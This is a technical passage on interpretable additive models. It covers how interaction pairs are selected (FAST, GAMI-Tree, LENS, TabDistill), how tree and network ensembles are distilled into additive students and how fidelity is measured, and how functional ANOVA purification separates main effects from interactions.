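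Koike compared a model made of 15 such terms with EBMs. On bike-rental data, the model's root mean squared error was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairs and 49.4 for an EBM with the default number of pairs (65 for 13 features). On California house prices, the model's error was 0.589, worse than both the EBM without pairs (0.550) and the EBM with pairs (0.462). A few simple surfaces can therefore capture a strong interaction, but they may be a poor substitute for flexible single-feature curves.

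### True pairs and false ones

In most real data, nobody knows which pairs of features truly interact, so tests of FAST's ranking need artificial data. Lou and colleagues generated 10,000 cases from a formula with ten features, in which 11 of the 45 pairs interact. FAST put ten of the 11 at the top of its list. The pair it missed interacted so weakly that a pair with no interaction left an equally strong pattern in the residuals.

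Two older methods put all 11 pairs at the top of their rankings. One tests the significance of each pair in a model that contains all of them. The other, Grove, compares ensembles that can model a given interaction with ensembles that cannot. Both took thousands of times longer than FAST, and Grove ran for almost a week. FAST took about ten seconds, with less than one second spent on ranking and the rest on fitting the curves.

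The ranking becomes less reliable as the number of pairs grows. In tests on random formulas with ten features and a million cases, FAST usually ranked every true pair above every false one. With 100 features, it needed at least a million cases to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Eight bins worked best. Fewer bins can hide an interaction, and more bins make it easier to mistake noise for one.

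Correlated features can also produce false pairs. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ interact, and that x₆ closely follows x₁ but has no effect of its own. The pair (x₂, x₆) will then seem to interact too, which can mislead any method that examines pairs in isolation. Lou and colleagues tested this case with correlations of 0.5 and 0.95, fitting terms for the top 20 pairs. When the false pair made the list, the standard deviation of its term shrank quickly as boosting continued, presumably because the true pair explained the same residuals better. An analyst could then drop the false pair. But the experiment used only one formula with one misleading feature, and kept a generous 20 of the 45 possible pairs.

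In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) gave FAST a harder test. They generated 20,000 cases with 50 features, and only three of the 1,225 pairs interacted. FAST only ranks pairs, so they used the model's error on validation data to choose how many to keep, up to 20. This method always kept the maximum. The list included all three true pairs every time, but the other 17 (85%) were false. On ten standard test formulas, FAST found 90% of the true pairs, and 51% of the pairs it chose were false.

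Most of the false pairs in the first test included one feature with a real effect of its own. The single-feature curve had not fully captured that effect, and the pair term captured some of what was left. Such a term makes predictions more accurate, so checking validation error will not remove it, but a reader who takes its heat map as evidence that the two features interact will be wrong. The rule for choosing the number of pairs partly caused these error rates, though users of GA2Ms do commonly choose that number by accuracy.

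### Repeating the search

*Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAMI-Tree, which changes both the filter and the two-stage procedure. For each pair, its filter fits two small trees to the residuals. One splits on the first feature and fits a bent line in the second feature within each leaf, and the other reverses the roles. The filter ranks the pairs by the smaller of the two errors.

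This more flexible surface can detect patterns that cancel out when averaged within four quadrants. For example, if the residuals alternate between +1 and −1 on a 4 × 4 checkerboard, cutting each feature in the middle leaves as many +1s as −1s in every quadrant, so the predictions are all zero. Even the best cuts remove only one-ninth of the squared error, although the two features together determine the residual exactly.

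Hu and colleagues tested a formula with a similar pattern, in which two of the four interactions were sine waves. When the features had a correlation of 0.5, FAST missed both sine waves and GAMI-Tree found them. With 50,000 cases, the test error was 0.50 for an EBM and 0.28 for GAMI-Tree, where noise alone accounts for 0.25. They chose the sine waves because they expected FAST to have difficulty with them, so the result shows that the weakness exists but not how often it matters. With 50 features, GAMI-Tree's filter ranked all the pairs in about two seconds for 100,000 cases and in about a minute for ten million.

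GAMI-Tree also repeats the whole process for up to five rounds. Each round fits curves, selects ten pairs by default, and fits them, and the next round works on the new residuals. In a formula with eight interactions and correlated features, the first round missed two of the weaker interactions because false pairs that resembled the stronger ones ranked above them. Once the model had accounted for the stronger interactions, the false pairs fell in the ranking, and the second round ranked the two missing pairs first. The EBM, which searches only once, did not find them.

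Repeating the stages also corrects errors caused by freezing the single-feature curves. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) gives the example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. If the two features are highly correlated, the product x₁x₂ behaves much like x₁² or x₂². The first stage therefore fits part of the product with the single-feature curves, leaving only the remainder for the pair term.

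One simulation from 2022 separates the effect of fitting order from the choice of pairs. The formula contained all 45 pairwise products of ten features, and every method included all 45 pairs. With 500,000 cases and uncorrelated features, the EBM's test error was 0.26, close to the noise level. With a correlation of 0.5, the EBM's error rose to 0.69, while GAMI-Tree's was 0.56 after one round and 0.27 after repeated rounds. The large error therefore came mostly from the order of fitting, and a large data set did not prevent it.

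On real data, the advantage was much smaller. For the logarithm of hourly bike rentals, GAMI-Tree had a test error of 0.103 and the EBM 0.107, and both methods ranked the same three pairs highest. In simulations with yes/no outcomes, all the methods performed about equally well.

### Shorter lists and smaller searches

FAST provides no cutoff for its ranking of pairs. *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling* (2025) proposes a statistical test for choosing them. After an additive model is fitted, the test calculates a p-value for the product of the two features in each candidate pair, correcting for the use of the same data to select the model's single-feature effects.

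Gao and Sun's method, LENS, uses replication instead. It trains two models of the same kind on separate parts of the data. For each pair of features, it averages each model's predictions at every combination of the two features' values, then subtracts the single-feature effects from the resulting table. On the four-cell table, this leaves the pattern of +1 and −1. If the second model gives +0.8 and −0.8 in the same cells, it has reproduced 80% of the pattern. LENS keeps a pair if the reproduced part is clearly more than a quarter of the original strength and also large enough to matter, by default at least 2% of the spread of the predictions.

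On French car-insurance data, the first model's strongest interaction was between vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it, so LENS rejected it. On the artificial data with three true pairs, LENS returned exactly those three in 19 of 20 runs.

However, LENS misses weak interactions. On the ten test formulas, it selected no false pairs but found only 62% of the true ones when it used boosted trees, compared with 90% for FAST. Replication also helps little when features are close copies of each other, because both models can make the same mistake. In a test with one true pair and noisy copies of its two features, LENS with boosted trees nearly always kept two false pairs alongside the true one. With neural networks, it returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs.

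Other methods reduce the number of pairs to examine. *GAMI-Net* uses the FAST ranking but considers a pair only if at least one of its features has a single-feature effect in the model, a condition called *heredity*. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) combines heredity with information from a partially trained neural network. Requiring heredity saves time but rules out some real interactions. If the +1s and −1s in the four-cell example were the original outcomes instead of the residuals, neither feature would have an effect on its own, and a method that required heredity would never examine the pair.

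*Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025) avoids this requirement. It first screens individual features for the traces that an interaction leaves in them, then searches for pairs only among the features that pass. If 30 of 1,000 features pass, the number of pairs falls from 499,500 to 435. According to the paper, the traces vanish only under exact symmetries that are rare in practice.

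### Taking interactions from a foundation model

A model that already predicts well must have captured the important interactions in some form, so an analyst can look for them in that model instead of in the residuals of a GAM. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, April 2026) presented TabDistill, which looks for interactions in TabPFN. TabPFN is a *tabular foundation model*, a large neural network trained on many synthetic data tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

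TabDistill works as follows:

1. Give TabPFN the data set.
2. For each case, hide different sets of features and record how TabPFN's prediction changes.
3. Use a program called SPEX to summarise these changes in a short formula, and list the groups of features with important joint effects.
4. Count how often each group appears across all the cases, and keep the k most frequent.
5. Fit an EBM with those groups as its interaction terms.

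SPEX's formula assigns a coefficient to each group of features. Suppose that the four-cell table gave the predictions for one case, with 0 for a hidden feature and 1 for a visible one. The formula would be

4 − 3(−1)^x₁ − 2(−1)^x₂ + 1(−1)^(x₁ + x₂)

The last coefficient, 1, is the interaction. With many features, there are too many possible groups to check each one, so SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients matter and finds them from a limited number of queries.

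Despite its name, TabDistill trains the EBM on the true labels rather than on TabPFN's outputs. It uses TabPFN only to suggest which terms to include, so a bad suggestion can waste a term but cannot pass TabPFN's errors directly into the predictions.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on 35 regression and 44 classification data sets. They compared it with FAST, with six variants that score the groups differently, and with RuleFit, which takes its interactions from the rules in a random forest. Each method supplied between one and eight interactions for an EBM. The table shows each method's average rank among the nine, where lower is better.

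| | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (mean absolute error), all list lengths | 3.52 | 4.64 | 5.16 |
| with one interaction | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 |
| with eight interactions | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 |
| Classification (F1 score), all list lengths | 3.05 | 3.81 | 4.31 |

TabDistill's lead over FAST was largest when the EBM was limited to one interaction in regression and three in classification. But FAST was ahead with five and six interactions on AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

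Ranks do not show how large a difference is, and one case study suggests that it can be small. In predictions of the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, the average error was $536 with TabDistill's top ten interactions and $540 with FAST's. TabDistill also has an advantage in this comparison because it can choose groups of three or more features, while FAST can choose only pairs. Half of TabDistill's ten interactions for the Fiats were such groups, including one of vehicle model, latitude and longitude. A single heat map cannot show such a group, so a model that includes them is harder to read than one with the same number of terms that uses only pairs.

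All 79 data sets had fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. Nine features form only 36 pairs, so the results provide little evidence about problems where the search is difficult. Larger problems would also take a lot of computation. With 500 queries for each of 1,500 cases, TabPFN must make 750,000 predictions, whereas FAST makes a quick pass through the data for each pair. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the method is computationally demanding, and also warn that TabDistill can pick up spurious interactions from the foundation model.

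*META-ANOVA* (2024) also uses a trained black box to discard unnecessary interactions before it fits an additive model. But it fits that model to the black box's predictions instead of the labels, so the black box is a teacher in the usual distillation sense.

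## Training an additive model on an ensemble's outputs

To distil an ensemble into an additive model, an analyst keeps the usual fitting software and replaces the column of recorded outcomes with the teacher's outputs. Boosting or penalised splines then work as they do on any other data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of points, and set some of them aside for testing.
2. Send every point to the teacher and record its output.
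3. Fit the student's curves to these outputs by least squares, stopping when the error on a validation sample no longer falls.
4. Compare the student with the teacher on the test points.
5. If the match is poor, add pair terms and fit again.

The choice of points matters more than it may seem, because it can change the curves even when the teacher stays the same.

### Which points to send

The teacher's training cases are the easiest points to obtain, but Ba and Caruana warned that the teacher has probably overfitted them. In a random forest, each tree's random sample contains about 63% of the training cases, and a fully grown tree gives each of those cases its recorded label. About 63% of the trees therefore vote for a training case's recorded label, even if that label is wrong. A student trained to copy these votes learns as much from the labels as from the forest.

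The problem is worse for tabular foundation models, which take the labelled training rows as input when they predict. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) report in *Pocket Foundation Models* that, in a five-class problem, such a model typically spreads its probability over two or three classes when it scores a new case, but gives the true class more than 99.9% when the case is among its input rows. They address this with *out-of-fold* labelling, splitting the training data into five parts and scoring each part with a teacher fitted on the other four. Using three or ten parts instead made no noticeable difference to the students' accuracy.

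Out-of-fold labelling makes sense when the aim is an accurate student, but the labels come from five models that are not the one the analyst wants to explain. If the teacher is a forest, the analyst can get a closer substitute by scoring each training case with only the trees that were not trained on it. Using cases that the teacher was not trained on at all is better still.

An analyst can also generate any number of points, but drawing each feature separately produces cases that never occur, such as a hot day with a freezing "feels like" temperature. The training data had no such cases, so the teacher's outputs for them are close to arbitrary, yet the student will still fit its curves to those outputs. It is safer to generate points by making small changes to real cases.

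### Which output to copy

An ensemble classifier's class labels are poor training targets, since "yes" can mean a probability of 51% or 99%. Its logits (log-odds) are better targets for an additive student, because the student adds its terms on that scale. A boosted classifier already computes a sum on the log-odds scale, so the analyst can use that sum directly as the target.

A forest's output is usually the share of its trees that vote "yes". If all the trees agree, this share is exactly 0 or 1, and its logit is infinite. Adding half a vote to each side keeps the logit finite. With 100 trees, a unanimous "yes" then has a logit of log(100.5 / 0.5) = 5.3, and a vote of 99 to 1 has a logit of 4.2. Capping the probabilities also works, but the choice of cap is arbitrary and has a large effect. A cap of 0.999 gives a unanimous "yes" a logit of 6.9, while a cap of 0.999999 gives it 13.8. Under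 squared error, the difference between a unanimous case and an evenly split one counts four times as much with the second cap.

The analyst could instead train the student directly on the probabilities, using an identity link. This avoids infinite targets, but the student can predict values below 0 or above 1. Changing the link also changes which interactions the student must handle.

Some distillation methods mix the true labels into the target. Tanna and colleagues weight the teacher's outputs at 70% and the labels at 30%. But in a test on five small data sets with neural students, the labels alone gave a higher AUC (another name for AUROC), 0.863 against 0.829. Labels can help a student's accuracy, but a curve fitted to a mixture doesn't describe either the teacher or the data.

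### Fitting the student and measuring fidelity

The student's curves can be built from either trees or splines. Tan and colleagues compared the two on five data sets and found almost no difference. On bike rentals, for example, both students had an error of 0.98. The teachers in that comparison were neural networks, whose outputs change continuously, but a tree ensemble's outputs jump at its thresholds, so curves built from trees are the more natural choice for copying one.

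The analyst can report fidelity as a root mean squared difference, in the units of the teacher's output, or as the share of the teacher's variance that the student reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ (F(x) − S(x))² / Σ (F(x) − F̄)²

Here F̄ is the teacher's average output, and the sums run over test points that played no part in fitting the student.

A low score does not always mean that the teacher is far from additive. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* distils a neural network that sets the output of a Belgian offshore wind farm. An EBM student with pairwise interactions reached an R² of 0.61, but LightGBM, a boosted-tree model with no limit on its interactions, reached only 0.72. Since LightGBM still missed 28% of the variance, most of the 39% that the EBM missed probably had causes other than its additive form. Fitting an unrestricted student alongside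 the additive one is an easy way to check for this.

Fidelity is also an imperfect measure of how well the student performs the teacher's task. In simulations on six months of real data, the farm's average cost for deviating from its planned output was €3.22 per megawatt per quarter-hour without control. The network cut this to €0.21 and the EBM to €0.36. The EBM achieved most of the network's savings even though it often set a different power level.

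### What an additive student does with an interaction

When the teacher has interactions and the student has no pair terms, least squares fitting gives the *best additive approximation*, the sum of curves with the smallest average squared difference from the teacher's outputs over the chosen points.

Suppose a teacher outputs 0, 4, 2 and 10 in the four cells, with the points spread equally over the cells. The student outputs −1, 5, 3 and 9, as boosting did on this table earlier, and leaves the interaction in the residuals. The teacher's outputs have a variance of 14, and the student misses each by 1, so it explains 13/14, or 93%, of the variance.

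The student's first curve rises by 6, the average of the teacher's rises of 4 and 8. It therefore doesn't match the teacher's rise in any case, even though the student's fidelity is 93%.

In *Transparent Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues studied the same effect with a formula of ten features, each distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. Besides single-feature effects, the formula contains the interaction terms x₁x₂, |x₃|^(2|x₄|) and sec(x₃x₅x₆). They trained a neural network on 50,000 cases and distilled it into additive student models.

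Averaged over x₃, the second of these terms equals 1/(2|x₄| + 1), which has a sharp peak at x₄ = 0. The student's curve for x₄ had the same peak. The product x₁x₂, however, averages zero at every value of x₁ and of x₂, so it did not change either feature's curve. The students' outputs differed from the network's by 0.35 (root mean square). The product has a standard deviation of 1/3, so if the network had learned it fully, it would account for about nine-tenths of the squared difference. The strongest interaction in the formula therefore did not appear in the graphs and could be detected only from the fidelity score.

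Averaging can also produce a curve that leads to wrong decisions. In the wind-farm study, one curve raised the farm's power whenever the farm had produced more than planned so far in the quarter-hour, and lowered it whenever the farm had produced less. This is reasonable if the farm is deliberately holding back power, since it continues the same strategy. But output can also differ from the plan because the wind forecast was wrong, and following the curve would then prolong the deviation. The researchers replaced the curve with a pair term that also depends on the forecast error.

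### How the mix of points changes the curves

The best additive approximation depends on how common each combination of features is among the points. The table below lists the cells in the order (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1). The teacher's outputs for these cells stay fixed at 0, 4, 2 and 10, and only the points change.

| Share of points in each cell | Student's outputs | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Variance explained |
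|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | −1, 5, 3, 9 | 6 | 4 | 93% |
| 40%, 10%, 40%, 10% | −0.4, 5.6, 2.4, 8.4 | 6 | 2.8 | 92% |
| 45%, 5%, 5%, 45% | −0.2, 5.8, 3.8, 9.8 | 6 | 4 | 98% |

In the second row, the features are still independent, but only 20% of the points have x₁ switched on. Switching on x₂ adds 2 to the teacher's output when x₁ is off and 6 when x₁ is on. The student's curve averages these two effects, weighted by the share of points with x₁ off and on, which gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 instead of 4. Two hospitals that distilled the same risk model on their own patients could therefore get different curves, each correct for that hospital's patients.

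In the third row, the features usually agree. Fidelity rises to 98%, although the teacher's interaction is as strong as before. The student is now off by 1.8 in the two cells where the features disagree, but those cells hold only a tenth of the points. A high score can thus mean that few points fall where missing the interaction causes large errors. An analyst who cares about unusual cases should measure fidelity on them separately.

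Weighting the points has the same effect as changing their mix. The wind-farm researchers gave more weight to moments when the network earned more than a simple price rule would have. In their expert-designed EBM, this left R² at 0.57 but lowered the average cost from €0.63 to €0.58. The weighting did not improve the student's overall match to the network, but it moved some of the errors to moments when they cost less.

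### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the right curves for a real black box, so Tan and colleagues set up tests where the right curves were known. One test used the interaction-free formula from their experiment with a poor teacher. A larger network, with two hidden layers of 512 units, had an error of 0.14 on this formula, and its additive student had an error of 0.12. The student's curves followed the formula's general shape but missed some finer detail. To find out whether the network had missed this detail too, Tan and colleagues picked test points where the student's curves differed from the formula's. The network's error was higher at these points than at points where the curves agreed, so the differences showed where the network was less accurate.

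The researchers also altered real bike rental records by adding 1.0 to the outcome wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, then retrained the network and distilled it again. The new humidity curve had an abrupt bump in that range. In another test, they trained a network on pneumonia records in which medical experts had sorted blood oxygen and breathing rate into a few ranges. They then trained the student on the network's outputs and the original, unsorted measurements. The student's curves still had steps at the edges of the experts' ranges, which it could have learned only from the network.

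The curves are harder to interpret when features are correlated. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18. They did not change the "feeling" temperature, which has a correlation of 0.988 with the actual temperature, but after distillation the curves for both features had a bump. The network may have used both features, or the student may have divided the effect between them, and a reader cannot tell which from the curves. Readers should therefore interpret the curves of closely related features together.

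These tests are good evidence that distilled curves reflect the teacher and not just the data. But they rely mostly on comparing graphs of a few features by eye, and all the teachers were neural networks.

### Students beside their teachers

The table below compares the larger network with its additive student, the same student with pair terms, and three other ways of turning the network into a sum of curves. All the figures measure accuracy against the true outcomes. The figures for Bikeshare (hourly bike rentals) and Loan (risk scores from an online lender) are root mean squared errors, where lower is better. Those for Magic (signals recorded by a telescope), Pneumonia (patient records) and FICO (credit records) are AUC in percent, where higher is better.

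| | Network | Student | Student with pairs | Partial dependence | Averaged Shapley values | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikeshare | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Loan | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 4.31 | 5.10 | 6.04 |
| Magic | 94.06 | 90.75 | 90.75 | 82.78 | 88.98 | 80.95 |
| Pneumonia | 82.18 | 82.24 | 82.23 | 82.15 | 82.31 | 81.88 |
| FICO | 79.37 | 79.42 | 79.44 | 79.47 | 79.36 | 79.28 |

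On Bikeshare, the student's error is more than twice the network's, probably because the effect of the hour depends on the kind of day. People commute by bike in the morning and late afternoon on working days but not at weekends, and a single curve for the hour has to average the two patterns. Adding pairs closes 63% of the gap. Distillation itself seems to have added little error. The rentals are in hundreds, so an error of 0.98 means 98 bikes, which is close to Koike's result for an EBM without pairs trained on the actual rentals.

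On Pneumonia and FICO, the student and the network perform almost equally well. These are the two smallest data sets and have the most features, so a flexible model has little data to learn interactions from and can easily overfit. Even a sparse linear student comes close, with an AUC of 82.06 on Pneumonia and 79.16 on FICO. Whether a student matches its teacher's accuracy therefore depends mainly on how much of that accuracy comes from interactions.

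The result on Magic is harder to explain. The network performs much better than the student, but adding pairs changed neither the student's score nor its spread between runs. Pairs did help on Magic when Lou and colleagues trained on the true labels in 2013. So the data probably contain useful pairs, and the score may have stayed the same more because of how the pairs were fitted than because of the network.

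Tan and colleagues also distilled a small network with eight hidden units. On the Pneumonia dataset, the student model was slightly more accurate than the network, but their outputs differed by 0.30 in log odds, enough to change a predicted risk of 10% to 13%.

The small networks were generally easier to copy than the large ones, but their students were no better at the original task and sometimes worse. On Loan, the small network's student had an error of 2.82, compared with 2.35 for the large network's student. Choosing the teacher with the best fidelity score could therefore produce a less accurate student.

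When Tan and colleagues posted the first version of this work in January 2018, they called the results inconclusive. They had tried GA2M students on four data sets, and the students matched their networks on the two classification problems but not on the two regression problems. On Bikeshare, for example, the student's error was 0.68 and the network's was 0.43. As the table shows, later versions did not remove this gap.

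The first version also included GA2Ms trained directly on the true outcomes. They were more accurate than the distilled GA2Ms at predicting incomes (an AUC of 0.93 against 0.90) and store sales (an error of 1.03 against 1.20), and slightly less accurate on the other two data sets. An analyst who has the true outcomes and only wants an accurate, readable model may gain nothing from distilling a teacher. Distillation is more useful for studying the teacher itself.

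### Other ways to draw one curve per feature

Partial dependence sets a feature to the same value in every case, averages the teacher's predictions, and repeats this for other values. Shapley values divide each prediction among the features, and averaging a feature's Shapley values at each of its values gives a curve. The gradient method multiplies a feature's value by the slope of the teacher's output in that feature, and averages over the cases. It would fail on a tree ensemble, whose output is flat except where it jumps, so the slope is always zero or undefined.

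The distilled student was clearly the most accurate of the four methods on Loan and Magic. Its lead on Bikeshare was small, and the differences on Pneumonia and FICO were negligible. This is partly to be expected, since only distillation fits the curves together so that their sum matches the teacher. The other methods work out each curve separately, with nothing to make the errors in one curve offset those in another.

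Correlated features can make the difference extreme. Suppose a teacher computes x₁x₂, and the two features average zero and are almost identical. Setting x₁ to 2 in every case gives an average prediction of 2 × 0 = 0, and any other value also gives 0. Both partial-dependence curves are therefore flat, and their sum captures none of the variation in the teacher's predictions. On the actual data, however, x₁x₂ is almost equal to x₁², so a distilled student can fit two U-shaped curves and match the teacher nearly perfectly. The U shape is accurate for cases like those in the data, but if x₁ changes while x₂ stays fixed, the teacher's output changes linearly.

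Shapley values are far more accurate before averaging, with errors of 0.37 on Bikeshare and 1.99 on Loan, close to the network's own. They add up to each prediction by construction, but the same temperature can have a different Shapley value in every case, so no single curve can show its effect. Averaged gradients can also be dominated by a few extreme slopes. For the small network on Magic, 99% of the slopes were between −5.6 and 6, but 16 were above 1,000 or below −1,000. The resulting curves had an error of 35.40 relative to the network's outputs, compared with 1.12 for the distilled student.

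A close match in the total does not guarantee that each feature gets the right share. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, tested partial dependence, Shapley values and three other methods on thousands of formulas whose true contributions they knew. Some explanations added up to the right prediction but assigned contributions to the wrong features, and the methods did worse as the number of features and interactions grew. They did not test distilled additive models, but the two bumps in the temperature test show that such models can have the same problem.

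### Tree ensembles as teachers

The depth of an ensemble's trees limits the interactions a student has to copy. A leaf at depth two depends on at most two features, so an ensemble of depth-two trees is a sum of single-feature curves and pairwise terms, on the scale where the trees' outputs are added. A GA2M with the right pairs could copy it exactly. Deeper trees can contain interactions among more features, and in a random forest's fully grown trees there is no practical limit on how many features can interact.

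An experiment by Jia and colleagues fits this argument. They trained a decision tree, replaced the labels with its predictions, and fitted an EBM with ten pairwise terms to the result. They increased the tree's depth from one to ten, which made its rules more complex and less smooth. At every depth, TabPFN, a foundation model with no limit on its interactions, matched the tree more closely than the EBM did. But the teacher was a single tree, and the students were trained only on its class labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about copying the smoother scores of an ensemble.

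Published results suggest that readable student models can closely match real ensembles. In one experiment in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger and Dandl, 2023), a tree with four leaves and a small model in each reached a fidelity of 0.99 to a teacher made of boosted trees.

Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, worked with boosted ensembles that predict how many claims a car-insurance customer will make. They used six data sets with between 67,856 and 677,925 customers, and the ensembles had between 474 and 3,216 trees. Their method takes some of its information from the ensemble and some from the data:

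1. Compute the ensemble's partial-dependence curve for each feature.
2. Group values of the feature at which the curve has similar heights, allowing at most 15 groups.
3. Select the ensemble's stronger pairs, and group their cells in the same way.
4. Fit a model with one number for each group to the customers' actual claims.

The finished model is a GA2M with step-shaped curves and a logarithmic link. On average, it reproduced 90% of the variance in the ensemble's predictions, ranging from 78% to 99%. Its prediction error, measured by a standard score for counts, was on average 0.64% higher than the ensemble's. For Norwegian car insurance, a model with 12 numbers reproduced 99% of the variance in the predictions of 793 trees. The trees in these ensembles had a depth of two, so each leaf depends on at most two features. This made the ensembles relatively easy for a student with pairwise terms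 to reproduce, although Henckaerts and colleagues say such trees can model interactions of three features.

The choice of fidelity measure affects how good these results look. On the largest data set, the additive model's R² was 0.78, but its average correlation with the ensemble was 0.92. Correlation ignores differences in level and spread, so an additive model can score well on it even if all its predictions are too close to the average.

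The ensemble determines the groups and the pairs, but the last step fits the numbers to actual claims, so the ensemble is not strictly a teacher. Even so, the model matched the ensemble better than did two surrogates trained directly on the ensemble's predictions, a linear model (75% of the variance on average) and a tree of depth four (78%). This shows that two models can agree closely without either copying the other, because both have learned the same patterns from the same customers. It does not show that true outcomes are better targets than a teacher's outputs, because both surrogates also had a more restricted form.

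## Separating single-feature effects from interactions

Once a model includes pair terms, its predictions no longer determine its graphs. Anyone can add an amount to a feature's curve at each of its values and subtract the same amounts from a heat map that contains the feature, and every prediction stays the same. The four-cell outputs 0, 4, 2 and 10, for example, satisfy

F = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂

and also

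F = 4 + 3s₁ + 2s₂ + s₁s₂

where each s is −1 when its feature is off and +1 when it is on. According to the first formula, switching x₁ on adds 4, and the interaction is as large as the effect of x₁. According to the second, switching x₁ on adds 6, and the interaction is the smallest term. A third version, 10 − 8(1 − x₁) − 6(1 − x₂) + 4(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), gives x₁ an effect of 8 and has an interaction only when both features are off. None of these is a mistake, because they give the effect of x₁ with x₂ off, averaged over x₂, and with x₂ on.

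Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give a similar example from logic. A model can represent AND with flat curves and a heat map that is 1 only where both features are on, or OR with flat curves and a heat map that is 1 wherever at least one feature is on. Moving each feature's average effect into its curve gives AND and OR identical curves, and leaves both heat maps with the same chequered pattern of +0.25 and −0.25, with the signs reversed, even though the original heat maps look like two kinds of interaction.

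Centring every term to average zero does not remove the ambiguity. In the first formula, the centred curve for x₁ still rises by 4, from −2 to +2. The ambiguity can be greater with numerical features, because x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1. The same function can therefore be written with two single-feature effects or with none.

### Functional ANOVA

*Functional ANOVA* (short for analysis of variance) removes the ambiguity by allowing a pair term to contain only what no sum of curves can reproduce. It splits a function into

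F(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

and continues up to a term that contains all the features. If the features are statistically independent, each term must average zero over any one of its features, whatever the values of the others. Only one set of terms meets this condition. Wassily Hoeffding gave the formulas in 1948, and the first three are

f₀ = E[F]

f₁(x₁) = E[F | x₁] − f₀

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = E[F | x₁, x₂] − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) − f₀

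Here E[F | x₁] is the average output among cases with a given value of x₁. If the four cells are equally common, the overall average is 4, and the average is 1 when x₁ is off and 7 when it is on. Subtracting the overall average gives −3 and +3 for the x₁ curve. The same steps give −2 and +2 for x₂ and leave +1 and −1 for the pair term, so functional ANOVA selects the second formula above.

The terms are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output, 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The interaction accounts for 1/14 of it, or 7%, and an additive student of this teacher misses that share. In the first formula, the terms have variances of 4, 1 and 3, which add up to only 8. The remaining 6 comes from correlations between the terms.

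Hoeffding's formulas fail when features depend on each other. Suppose the cells (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the cases. The average output is then 0.2 with x₁ off and 9.4 with x₁ on. The difference of 9.2 includes much of the effect of x₂, because x₂ is usually on when x₁ is.

Giles Hooker's 2007 version determines all the terms together. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features, so a pair term must average zero over the cases at each value of x₁ and at each value of x₂. The curves of different features may still be correlated. In the example, the constant is 4.8 and the curves are again ±3 and ±2. The pair term is +0.2 where the features agree and −1.8 where they disagree. Of the total variance of 23, the two curves contribute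 9 and 4, and their correlation adds 9.6 that belongs to neither feature alone.

For numerical features, Hooker's terms are unique if the data cover a whole rectangular region and their density there never falls to zero or grows without limit. For categorical features, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) show in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* that the terms are unique only if every combination of values is possible. If x₁ and x₂ always agreed, the only outputs would be 0 and 10, and the rise of 10 could be assigned to either curve or split between them in any proportion.

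### The purification algorithm

Lengerich and colleagues call the step from an arbitrary set of terms to the functional ANOVA terms *purification*. Their algorithm works on any model with piecewise-constant terms, such as an EBM or boosted trees, because it can store each curve as a list of numbers and each pair term as a table. For a pair, it takes these steps:

1. For each value of the first feature, find the weighted average of the pair term over the second feature. Subtract it from the pair term and add it to the first feature's curve.
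2. Do the same for each value of the second feature.
3. Repeat both steps until all the averages are zero.
4. Centre the curves and add what this removes to the constant.

Whatever the algorithm subtracts from one term it adds to another, so the predictions never change. If the model has terms with three or more features, the algorithm starts with the terms that have the most features and moves their averages into terms with one fewer feature.

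The table below shows these steps applied to 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂, with equal weights. It lists each curve's values with its feature off and on, and the pair term's values at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| | Constant | Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 0, 6 | 0, 2 | 0, −2, 0, 2 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0, 6 | −1, 3 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
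| After step 4 | 4 | −3, 3 | −2, 2 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

One pass is enough when the weights are equal, but when they are unequal, step 2 can disturb the averages that step 1 set to zero. Lengerich and colleagues state that the amount left to move at least halves with each step, and in their tests on random tables nearly all of it moved in the first pass. Strong correlation can slow this down. With the 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% shares, the averages left over after successive steps are 0.36, 0.29 and 0.23, a fall of only a fifth each time, which is still fast enough for a table of ordinary size.

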